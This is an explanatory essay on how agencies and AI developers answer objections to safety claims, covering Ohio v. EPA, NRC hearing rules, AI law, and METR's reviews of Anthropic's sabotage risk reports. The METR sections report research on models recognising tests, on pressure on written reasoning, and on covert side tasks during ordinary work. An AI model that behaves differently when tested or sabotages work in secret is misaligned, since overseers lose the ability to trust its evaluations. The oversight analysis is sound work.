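In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost at the Supreme Court over one missing explanation, even though it had published nearly 1,100 pages of replies to comments. Ozone pollution drifts across state borders, so US law requires each state to limit emissions that significantly worsen the air in other states. The EPA rejected the plans of 21 states, and two others had not submitted one, so it imposed a single federal plan on all 23.

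To decide how far power plants and factories had to cut their emissions, EPA looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which spending more would bring little further improvement. It applied the same cost limits in every state.

The Air Stewardship Coalition, an industry group, objected because EPA had proposed the federal plan before it finished rejecting the state plans. If EPA ended up treating the state plans differently, the group wrote, EPA "would be required to conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution". Other commenters warned that the rejections were legally flawed, so some states might drop out of the federal plan.

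In the final rule, EPA answered that if any state dropped out, the plan would "continue to be implemented as to any remaining jurisdictions". It cited the benefits to public health and the need for others to rely on the rule in their planning. It did not explain whether the same cuts would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Courts then suspended EPA's rejections of plans from 12 states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions EPA had meant to address.

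The Court voted five to four to suspend the federal plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, until the lower court could decide the case. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that EPA's reply showed it knew about the concern, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". States have different industries, so removing some of them from the plan might move the knee in the curve. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say for certain that EPA's analysis would have given the same result for a single state. The majority expected EPA to explain why the plan would still be cost-effective without some of the states, but not to analyse every combination of them.

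Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought that nobody had clearly raised this objection. The coalition had complained about the order in which EPA made its decisions, and EPA had answered by citing its legal deadline. The coalition's remark about new modelling was one unexplained sentence among thousands of pages of comments.

The dissenters also thought the objection was probably wrong. EPA seemed to have based its cost limits on nationwide data about what each technology costs and achieves. For example, it estimated that fully running one type of pollution control would cost a power plant about $1,600 per ton of nitrogen oxides, a figure that does not depend on which states are in the plan. EPA explained this in detail in April 2024, after the Court had heard the case, but the majority held that the law barred it from considering explanations EPA gave after issuing the rule.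 Barrett replied that another part of the same law lets courts overturn a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error.

The majority never found the plan itself unreasonable, and the dissenters' account of EPA's method is persuasive. EPA may therefore have lost because it left out a paragraph it could easily have written. The justices largely agreed that agencies must answer significant comments, but disagreed about how clearly a commenter must state an objection. When an objection is vague but would be serious on one reading, a developer would do well to answer that reading, especially if the answer is short.

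The developer of the chat assistant could make EPA's mistake. Suppose a critic asks whether the assistant would still be safe if its filter failed in some languages, and the developer replies that the other safeguards will keep running. The developer has understood the question but hasn't explained whether those safeguards would be enough. If the developer explains this only after release, the explanation may be correct, but readers can't tell whether anyone had thought of it when deciding to release the assistant.

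The consequences of failing to answer a comment vary. One court made the FCC explain a single point and let the rest of its decision stand. Another cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on companies buying back their own shares, partly because the agency had not responded to comments, according to Cooley PubCo (2024). The same article cites law professor Nicholas Bagley's summary of Barrett's broader worry, that courts should not be "fly-specking lengthy notice-and-comment records". If overlooking any sentence in a comment can invalidate a rule, that gives agencies a reason to spend time on defensive replies to trivial points and opponents a reason to bury important ones in long submissions.

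### Twenty million comments

In 2017, the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring certain traffic. It received more than 20 million comments, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. If the imaginary team of four reviewers spent ten minutes on each comment, they would need 400 years for a first look.

New York's attorney general found that a secret campaign funded by the broadband industry had sent millions of the comments to create a false impression of opposition to net neutrality, as Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* recounts. The attorney general also found that a college student had sent 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

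In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the repeal but sent part of the case back because the FCC had not adequately addressed the effects on public safety, access to utility poles and a subsidy for low-income customers. The number of comments did not decide the case. The FCC addressed the three issues in 2020 and kept the repeal.

Because the duty is to answer significant points, an agency can group comments that make the same point and answer them together. In *Ohio*, EPA summarised the complaint about the order of its decisions in its response document, identified the coalition's comment by number, and replied. This format saves work and shows commenters how the agency understood them. The coalition could see that EPA had read its comment as a complaint about timing.

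ACUS recommends that agencies use software to find identical or nearly identical comments. An agency may post one example from each set, but it should include the duplicates in the total it reports and give people a way to check that their comments arrived. In the recommendation, ACUS takes no position on whether the number of comments should influence the decision. While ACUS was drafting it, Free Press worried that it might portray mass comments from real people as a disruption, much like fraudulent ones. An AI developer could avoid giving that impression by publishing both the number of messages and the number of distinct objections.

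ACUS says agencies should also label comments they know a computer wrote, and say so if they rely on one in a final rule. This allows that a machine-written comment could be useful. But the law provides for comments from "interested persons", and ACUS notes that this could raise legal questions about software-generated comments.

ACUS adopted these recommendations in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Somebody with a chatbot can now express the same objection in 10,000 ways, and software that compares wording may treat them as 10,000 objections. An agency or AI developer therefore has to group messages by argument. A language model can help with this, but it might also group an unusual objection with common ones that it resembles. Even if a model did the sorting, a court would still ask whether the agency had answered the significant point. A developer could reduce the risk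 of misgrouping by having a person read a random sample from each group and every message that the model could not place.

### Admission to a nuclear licensing hearing

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stricter rules for people who want a formal hearing on a reactor licence. The NRC's *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions* requires them to show that the decision could affect their interests and to propose at least one admissible "contention", which is an objection they want the hearing to decide.

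The table applies the six general requirements that 10 CFR 2.309(f)(1) sets for each contention to the complaint about the chat assistant's two-week trial.

| Requirement | How a critic of the trial could meet it |
|---|---|
| State the specific issue | A two-week trial cannot show what a novice could do in a year |
| Briefly explain the basis | Laboratory skills take months to learn |
| Show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding | The safety case covers public release, when users would have more than two weeks |
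| Show that it is material to the findings the regulator must make | Without the trial, the claim that the assistant gives novices little help loses its support |
| Give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources | A chemist's statement and published studies of how long training takes |
| Show a genuine dispute with the applicant by citing the disputed passages, or by naming required information that is missing | The paragraph that draws a conclusion about all novices from the trial |

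A seventh requirement applies only to hearings held shortly before a new reactor starts operating under a combined construction and operating licence. The challenger must give initial evidence that the reactor does not or will not meet its acceptance criteria, and that this would endanger safety.

A contention that fails any applicable requirement is inadmissible. "Your tests are inadequate" would fail most of them. A transcript of an AI assistant explaining how to make a weapon would pass easily if the critic identified the claim it contradicted. An objection from a neighbour who has noticed a real problem but can't say which part of the application is wrong would fail, even though an engineer might recognise the problem immediately.

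Critics object that this system can keep out valid challenges. Challengers have to support a contention before they can get the applicant's relevant documents through the hearing process, and those documents may contain the best evidence. When the NRC tightened the requirements in 1989, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in court that the new requirements could keep material issues out of hearings. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in 1990 but left open challenges to how the NRC applied it in particular cases.

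The NRC defends the rule by pointing out that the law requires a hearing only when an affected person makes an acceptable request, and that courts have given it broad discretion to decide what is acceptable. People who do not get a hearing can still send written comments or speak at public meetings. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) justified an earlier overhaul as a way to focus everyone's limited resources. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) says that hearings have still sometimes led to long disputes over issues with little effect on safety or the environment.

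The NRC's staff must also review the safety of every application, whether or not anyone challenges it. If the hearing process excludes a valid objection, the staff may still find the problem. AI safety cases often get no such separate review, so applying the same entry requirements to objections would be riskier. NRC contentions also go by default to a licensing board that is independent of the applicant and has legal and technical expertise, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself which objections to consider.

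The option of naming missing information could be especially useful to critics of AI companies. A critic who hasn't seen the chat assistant's 1,000 test requests cannot prove that they resemble the training data, but can point out that the safety case omits who wrote them. The developer can answer in a sentence if it knows.

### Deadlines for nuclear challenges

New NRC rules on the timing of hearings took effect on December 3, 2026. According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), the stage at which the board considers evidence, which has often lasted nine months or longer, should now take about three and a half to four and a half months. The NRC expects 15 licensing proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. It expects to grant requests in about 60% of these proceedings and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing. The changes should reduce total yearly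 spending on contested cases from $59.9 million to $46.5 million.

Most of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. Hearings used to wait for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review, but will now generally begin as soon as the board admits a contention, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC also sorts cases by complexity, giving people 60 days to request a hearing in the most complex cases, 45 days for most licence renewals and amendments, and 30 days in the simplest.

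The requirements for admitting a contention stay the same. The NRC had proposed making challengers submit more of their evidence at the start but dropped the idea after public comment. The proposal would have made challenges even harder for people who lack access to the applicant's documents. The shorter deadlines may still exclude some of them, since an expert who needs six weeks to read an application cannot meet a 30-day limit.

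The NRC's March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), also dealt with people who keep raising new objections. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found a good reason for the delay, such as materially new information. Otherwise, someone could hold up certain licences just by filing another contention. After a set date, a contention would also have to meet the stricter standards for reopening the record. The NRC intended those standards to admit only critical issues.

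A developer that uses Assurance 2.0 has the same problem, because one new doubt can hold up its whole safety case. It could adopt a similar rule for the weeks before a release. Minor objections that arrived after a closing date would wait for the next edition of the safety case, but a demonstrated route to serious harm would still stop the release. Unlike the NRC's challengers, critics of an AI company may not see the safety case until the release, so a closing date would be fair only if the developer published a draft first.

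### What AI law requires

Under Article 89 of the European Union's AI Act, a company that builds a general-purpose AI model into its own product can complain to the EU's AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. These requirements resemble those for a nuclear contention, but a complaint does not lead to a hearing.

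Article 90 lets the Act's scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a reasoned "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The European Commission may then use its powers to request information from the developer or evaluate the model. The developer has to deal with the Commission but does not have to reply to the panel or to a company that complained. An independent researcher outside both groups can write to the AI Office, but can use either procedure only by persuading the panel or a company entitled to complain.

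State laws in the United States focus on incidents. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York will require reports within 72 hours when its RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. But an incident is something that has happened, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. An argument that a laboratory trial was too short is not an incident, even if the argument is correct and shows that an incident is likely.

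California comes closest to a duty to respond in its protections for employees. Large developers must give staff who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger, and must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to whoever reports one. An outside critic who reports the same danger has no right to an update.

Nothing in the AI Act, the California and New York laws, or US federal statutes requires a developer to answer outside criticism of its safety argument. If a US agency proposed rules for AI safety cases under the ordinary procedure, it would have to answer developers' significant comments, but developers would have to answer their own critics only if the final rules required it.

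## Case reports: how AI developers and safety researchers answered their critics

AI developers mostly answer outside criticism because they choose to or because they have an agreement with a reviewer. The fullest record of these answers comes from METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. METR sorts its objections by severity and often reports what happened to them, so readers can trace some from the original objection to the revised report.

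### Objections that changed a report

Anthropic wrote its first risk report for practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

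For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted draft, the internal review and some unpublished test data, and questioned Anthropic staff. It called an objection minor if it was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but left the conclusion standing, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion. An early version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant objections. The published version contained nine minor, three significant and no critical objections. Some of these were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more of the original objections than the totals suggest.

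Anthropic revised parts of a report after METR asked a routine question about training. Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic uses this text as evidence of what a model is trying to do. The text is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. METR asked how much of this pressure there had been, and Anthropic replied that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

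METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistency. This is a weak check, because if one in five of the relevant employees knew of a mistake, METR would miss it 80% of the time with a single interview.

The next review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version METR received on February 11, 2026. METR sent Anthropic a draft of the review two weeks later, and Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then reviewed the revision too, but it recommends reading the first review because that one describes the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

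The revision settled two of the eight significant issues and six of the 15 minor ones. METR says Anthropic made the changes in response to its questions and draft review. One of the two significant issues settled was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of harmful aims mainly in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results, although such aims could also arise at other stages. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Ideally, a test could prove such a statement wrong. Two of the minor issues were claims that Anthropic had made without explaining its reasoning.

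The table follows eight of METR's objections from these two reviews.

| Objection | Raised | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training may have affected the model's written reasoning | 2025 | Revision | Anthropic corrected its first answer |
| Readers cannot see how the models differ in ability | 2025 | Revision | Anthropic added a summary of the redacted details |
| Harmful aims could arise outside reinforcement learning | 2026 | Revision | Settled |
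| The abilities needed for sabotage are unclear | 2026 | Revision | Settled |
| Nobody explained why the model refuses less safety research | 2026 | Substantive answer, in private | METR withdrew the objection |
| The model may recognise tests | 2025 and 2026 | No answer that satisfied METR | Open in March 2026 |
| A staff survey is weak evidence about the model's abilities | 2026 | No answer that satisfied METR | Open in March 2026 |
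| The report omits an assumption about other companies | 2026 | No answer that satisfied METR | Open in March 2026 |

### Objections that stayed open

METR still found six significant issues when it reviewed the revised report. Several came from the same concern, that a model's good behaviour in a test shows little if the model can recognise the test. METR had rated a similar objection significant in 2025. Somebody has to measure how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes, because better wording cannot settle the objection.

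In August 2026, Anthropic included this problem in its risk report's list of limitations. By then, the objection had become something like a residual doubt. METR's reviews came earlier, but that does not prove Anthropic listed the problem because of them.

The survey was a smaller matter. Anthropic had written that none of 16 staff members thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But three had first said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, and the objection remained after the revision. The sample is also small. If 10% of all staff believed the model could do the job, there would be a 19% chance that none of 16 people picked at random did.

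At least one open objection was easy to fix. In 2025, Anthropic stated that its argument depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. It left this condition out in 2026. METR rated the omission significant and asked Anthropic to restore the condition, but it was still missing on March 3. Anthropic could have restored it in one sentence, unless it no longer thought the condition held.

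### Answers that only the reviewer saw

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the Opus 4.6 report, many of them in private. These answers led METR to drop three objections from its list of disagreements. For example, Anthropic had reported that the model was more willing than earlier ones to help with AI safety research, and METR wanted to know why before treating this as good news. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained, but readers don't know what the explanation was.

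Anthropic said it did not trust the model's result on one test because the test had failed to bring out the model's full ability. METR thought Anthropic should report the result anyway. Anthropic first told METR privately that the score was low, then added information to the revised public report.

METR was concerned about the model's high score on a test of whether it could carry out suspicious side tasks during ordinary work. Anthropic disclosed that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

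Answering a reviewer takes a lot of work. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of the February 2026 report and agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions in two months, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). If each answer took eight hours, the imaginary team of four would need three and a half weeks for this one reviewer.

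Uninvited reviewers can't expect this treatment. The outside group that applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument about scheming was examining a published document, and the company had no duty to reply. Such a group can find gaps in the reasoning, but if it suspects that an unpublished experiment would fill one, it can only say so and hope the company responds.

Even an invited reviewer cannot pass on everything it learns. The importance of the hidden material has varied widely between METR's reviews.

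| Review | What Anthropic withheld from the public | How much it mattered to METR |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Details of training, data filtering and differences between models | Only the comparisons between models were material |
| March 2026 | Five passages of the risk report | Little influence on the conclusions |
| October 2026 | Passages that included examples of worrying behaviour and how monitoring had responded | METR judged two kinds of risk to be higher than the public text suggested |
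| November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR could publish its main conclusions but not the evidence |

METR considered the redactions reasonable in the first two reviews. In October 2026, it recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Anyone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the company's monitoring, and only METR's review revealed this.

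### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has agreed every time that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its opinion of Anthropic's arguments has been much less consistent.

In May 2026, METR agreed with a report's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

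METR complained that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". This objection is narrow, since anyone with the survey data can check it quickly and a corrected figure settles it. But METR also thought that the survey had too few participants, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It added that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. Correcting the count would not answer any of these other objections. After Anthropic proposed changes, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

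The objections were immaterial to the decision about Opus 4.6, but a developer would be wrong to dismiss them just because the conclusion was right. Anthropic will use similar arguments for later, more capable models, and the objections could be material to those decisions if METR has no reassuring evidence of its own.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues made a similar point about misalignment. They agreed that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and little to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some incidents had also matched a kind of misalignment that the report had argued was unlikely. 春夏冬 lists METR's two main recommendations: to have people test the whole monitoring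 system by attacking it, and to add to the list of risks the danger that AI might distort the company's own safety decisions.

Five days before this review came out, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get much wider access. It was therefore not responding to the published review, though it may have seen a draft. METR had written in March that it wanted Anthropic's control over its reviews limited to redactions, with no general right of veto. The October terms set that limit, but by then Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment for other reasons too, so the timing does not show how much METR's request contributed.

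METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the reviewers' wider access, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In the accompanying review of the August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. On November 10, five days after both documents appeared, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

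METR's objection appears to have prompted this revision, but Anthropic had the same internal data as METR and might have reached the decision anyway. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know what the company had planned to say before it saw METR's findings.

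### Two disputes over credit

Developers also face objections to claims about what their AI has achieved. Two such disputes in 2026 drew quick public replies.

In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called this "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre suspected people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

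The other dispute concerned OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI denied having seen that work and said that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

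Both companies gave substantive answers about whether a model had trained on certain conversations and whether certain employees could open them. Training records and access logs could settle these factual questions, but the companies hold the records, so outsiders have to take their word or find an auditor whom both sides accept. Even an objection narrow enough to check can therefore remain unresolved when the critic has no access to the records.

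How much the objections matter depends on which claim they challenge. The Navier–Stokes proof is correct regardless of who had the idea first, because a computer has checked it. But who had the idea first does matter to the claim that the AI found the method without outside help. That claim also affects safety, since an AI that can make discoveries unaided may be more dangerous than one that depends on human hints.

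### Criticism of a whole company

Broad criticism is harder to answer because no single fact would settle it. In October 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic and asked what kind of company it really was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, which is useful because Amodei treated the points differently.

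| Calvin's points | Examples | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Buying huge amounts of computing power, spending heavily on speeding up AI research | Ordinary business that predates the company's call to slow down |
| 5 and 6 | Dropping unilateral commitments to pause, adopting a second and weaker safety framework | Changes needed for flexibility |
| 7 to 9 | A letter to Congress that played down hacking incidents, a draft bill that would override some state laws | Anthropic could have handled these better |

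Amodei then listed things the company had done for safety at its own expense, such as supporting California's AI law and blocking many biology questions, and argued that a careful company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry. He had answered Calvin's larger question with a second list. Readers can accept every item on both lists and still disagree about the company, because neither list shows how much each item should count.

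The reply was still worth making. It turned one broad accusation into several smaller disagreements and conceded three of the nine points. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of it but welcomed a direct and substantial answer from a chief executive.

In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety went further and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. That is a measure of how many people share the judgement, not additional evidence about the models.

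The phrase could mean that Anthropic's current models are likely to cause a disaster, that the company is less careful than its rivals, or that no company building such powerful systems can be safe. METR's finding that the risk was low in July 2026 is relevant to the first meaning but barely to the other two. Before replying, Anthropic would have to say which meaning it was addressing.

The reasons given for the statement are more specific. One is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Another is that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Amodei had defended that decision in his answer to Calvin a month before the statement, so Anthropic already had a public position on it. But because that answer came first, it cannot count as a reply to the statement, and it does not address the charge of racing as the signatories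 made it.

On November 30, twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The statement may have influenced the decision, or the company may have already planned the delay.

A writer can answer overlapping criticisms from many people together. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, a research approach that seeks mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave, had heard many versions of the same few doubts. Nora Ammann, one of the researchers who proposed the approach, answered the critiques by category in a single post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Grouping critiques avoids a lot of repetition, but an unusual objection can end up in the wrong group. Quoting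 one real example of each objection would let critics see where this had happened.

### Letting an independent reviewer decide which objections count

A developer could avoid judging its own critics by having an outside reviewer read the objections, decide which are serious, and tell the developer which to answer.

METR's record somewhat supports this idea. Its reviewers found errors that the public could not have confirmed, asked follow-up questions until they got better answers, and graded each objection by its effect on the conclusion. They also withdrew objections when the answers were good, which a company's most committed opponents might be reluctant to do and its own employees might do too readily.

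The wider access that Anthropic announced in October makes the reviewer's job easier. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to study the information and publish their reasoning. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic has divided evaluators into three tiers:

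1. Evaluators in the first tier see only what Anthropic selects for a narrow study, and need its approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluators can say publicly whether they think the removal was justified.
3. Those in the third tier have the same publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. Six METR staff are the first in this tier.

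Even in the third tier, the company makes the final decision about whether information belongs to a category it may remove. METR can say what access it received, so the public might learn that Anthropic had removed something important without learning what it was.

Until October, Anthropic had the right to veto a whole review, which is more worrying than redaction. Suppose reviewers write five favourable reviews and five critical ones, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see five favourable reviews out of seven and think that 71% of reviewers were satisfied. While METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic let it say so publicly, which is a good protection because people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

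Funding creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, directly for evaluation work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not yet exist. METR is discussing using its own money for part of its work at Anthropic, but it has accepted access and tokens, which are units of AI model use, from Anthropic and several of its competitors. A reviewer that needs a company's cooperation for its next study has a reason to soften its criticism in the current one, even if the company doesn't pay it. METR's harsh reviews in May and October suggest that this has not stopped it from criticizing, though nobody can know what it would have written without the relationship.

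The developer also chooses the reviewer. A company could pick an organisation whose interests and methods suit it, and even an honest reviewer could then overlook the objections that matter most. METR specialises in what AI models can do by themselves, so it would be a poor judge of whether the chat assistant's two-week laboratory trial was too short. SecureBio might judge that well but have little to say about whether a model recognises tests. The August risk report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is not independent.

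Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a deeper objection. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could simply verify, so reviewers must rely heavily on judgement. If the evidence behind that judgement is secret, other researchers cannot criticise it or use it to develop better standards.

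In the November assessment, for example, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another competent group might have reached a different conclusion, but it could not have seen the evidence. Redaction does less harm when the hidden fact has only one reasonable interpretation, such as the name of the firm that wrote a set of test requests.

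Delegation therefore works best for factual questions with confidential answers. If a critic asked whether the chat assistant's test requests resemble its training examples, the reviewer could compare the two and publish the result without revealing either. For questions of judgement, the reviewer should publish each objection and explain how serious it seemed and why, as METR does, so that others can disagree.

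The developer could also appoint a second reviewer with separate funding and compare the two reviewers' lists of objections. A small overlap, like the one between the NeurIPS committees' ethics flags, would suggest that many serious objections were missing from both lists.

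## Experiments and surveys on what unanswered objections do to credibility

Most people who read a safety claim never see the developer's evidence or its private correspondence with reviewers. They may know only that somebody raised an objection and that the developer has not replied. Economists have a theory about how much confidence a careful reader should then lose. Psychologists have run experiments on how much trust real audiences lose, and people often don't react as the theory says a careful reader should.

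### Why silence can look like the worst news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove how good their product is gain nothing by keeping quiet, because buyers will assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

Suppose a critic asks what share of harmful requests the chat assistant's filter stops in languages other than English. The developer has run the test and can publish the true figure with proof, but cannot fake a better one. Readers know only that the figure lies between 90% and 100%, and they consider every value in that range equally likely. They might start by assuming that a silent developer has an average filter, but that assumption does not last:

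| Step | What readers take silence to mean | Who would do better by answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Developers above 95% |
| 2 | 92.5% | Developers above 92.5% |
| 3 | 91.25% | Developers above 91.25% |
| 4 | About 90.6% | Developers above 90.6% |
| End | 90% | Every developer above 90% |

A developer with a figure of 98% would rather publish it than let readers assume the average of 95%. Once all the developers above 95% have published, the silent ones lie between 90% and 95%, so their average is 92.5%. Developers above 92.5% then have a reason to publish too, and the process repeats down to the bottom of the range. A careful reader should therefore take silence to mean 90%.

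The argument holds only if the developer knows the answer, readers know that it does, publishing the proof has no downside, and readers follow the reasoning to the end. It fails when nobody has examined the objection, because a developer cannot hide an answer it does not have. Readers may still have a separate reason for doubt because, as Ballantyne argued, a large body of unexamined evidence may well contain something damaging.

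### How cost and volume weaken the inference

Answering an objection almost always takes work. Let c be the largest drop in the readers' estimate, in percentage points, that the developer would accept to avoid that work. A developer whose true figure is v will answer only if v − c is higher than the figure readers infer from silence.

If every developer below some threshold T stays silent, the average silent developer has a figure of (90 + T) / 2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

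T − c = (90 + T) / 2

This gives T = 90 + 2c, so silence means 90 + c on average.

| Cost of answering | Who stays silent | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer at 90% | 90% |
| 1 point | Developers below 92% | 91% |
| 3 points | Developers below 96% | 93% |
| 5 points or more | Everyone | 95% |

In the last row, silence doesn't change what the reader believes. The developer of the chat assistant could say in one sentence who wrote its 1,000 test requests, so a reader should worry if it doesn't. A reader should worry much less if the developer doesn't say whether a year-long laboratory trial would give a different result, because nobody can answer that without running one.

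A crowded inbox has a similar effect. Suppose that a reader thinks an objection has a 10% chance of being valid, and that the developer never replies to valid objections. The reader's conclusion then depends on how often the developer would have replied if the objection had been mistaken. If that chance is r, the probability that an unanswered objection is valid is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r))

| Objection | Chance of a reply if it is mistaken | Probability that it is valid, given silence |
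|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000, of which the developer answers 20 | 2% | 10.2% |
| Fairly well known, and takes some work to answer | 50% | 18% |
| Prominent, and takes one sentence to answer | 90% | 53% |

Silence on the first objection is almost no evidence that the critic is right, but if the last goes unanswered, the critic is more likely right than not. By this reasoning, Anthropic's failure to restore one sentence that METR had asked for was stronger evidence for the objection than the lack of an answer on whether models recognise tests, because answering that would take new research.

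The chance of a reply also rises with time, so silence after six months means more than silence after a week. If the developer has answered 20 trivial complaints but skipped the most serious one, a shortage of staff is a weaker excuse, because it evidently had time to reply.

### Readers who are not suspicious enough

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the disclosure argument with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. If the argument held for real people, receivers would have treated silence as the worst news and almost every sender would have revealed the truth.

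Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

The filter example shows why senders can profit from this. Suppose answering takes no effort, but readers take silence to mean 93% instead of 90%. Every developer below 93% then stays silent. Their average figure is 91.5%, so readers overestimate the silent developers' filters by 1.5 points on average. The worst developer gains the most, because readers overestimate its filter by three points.

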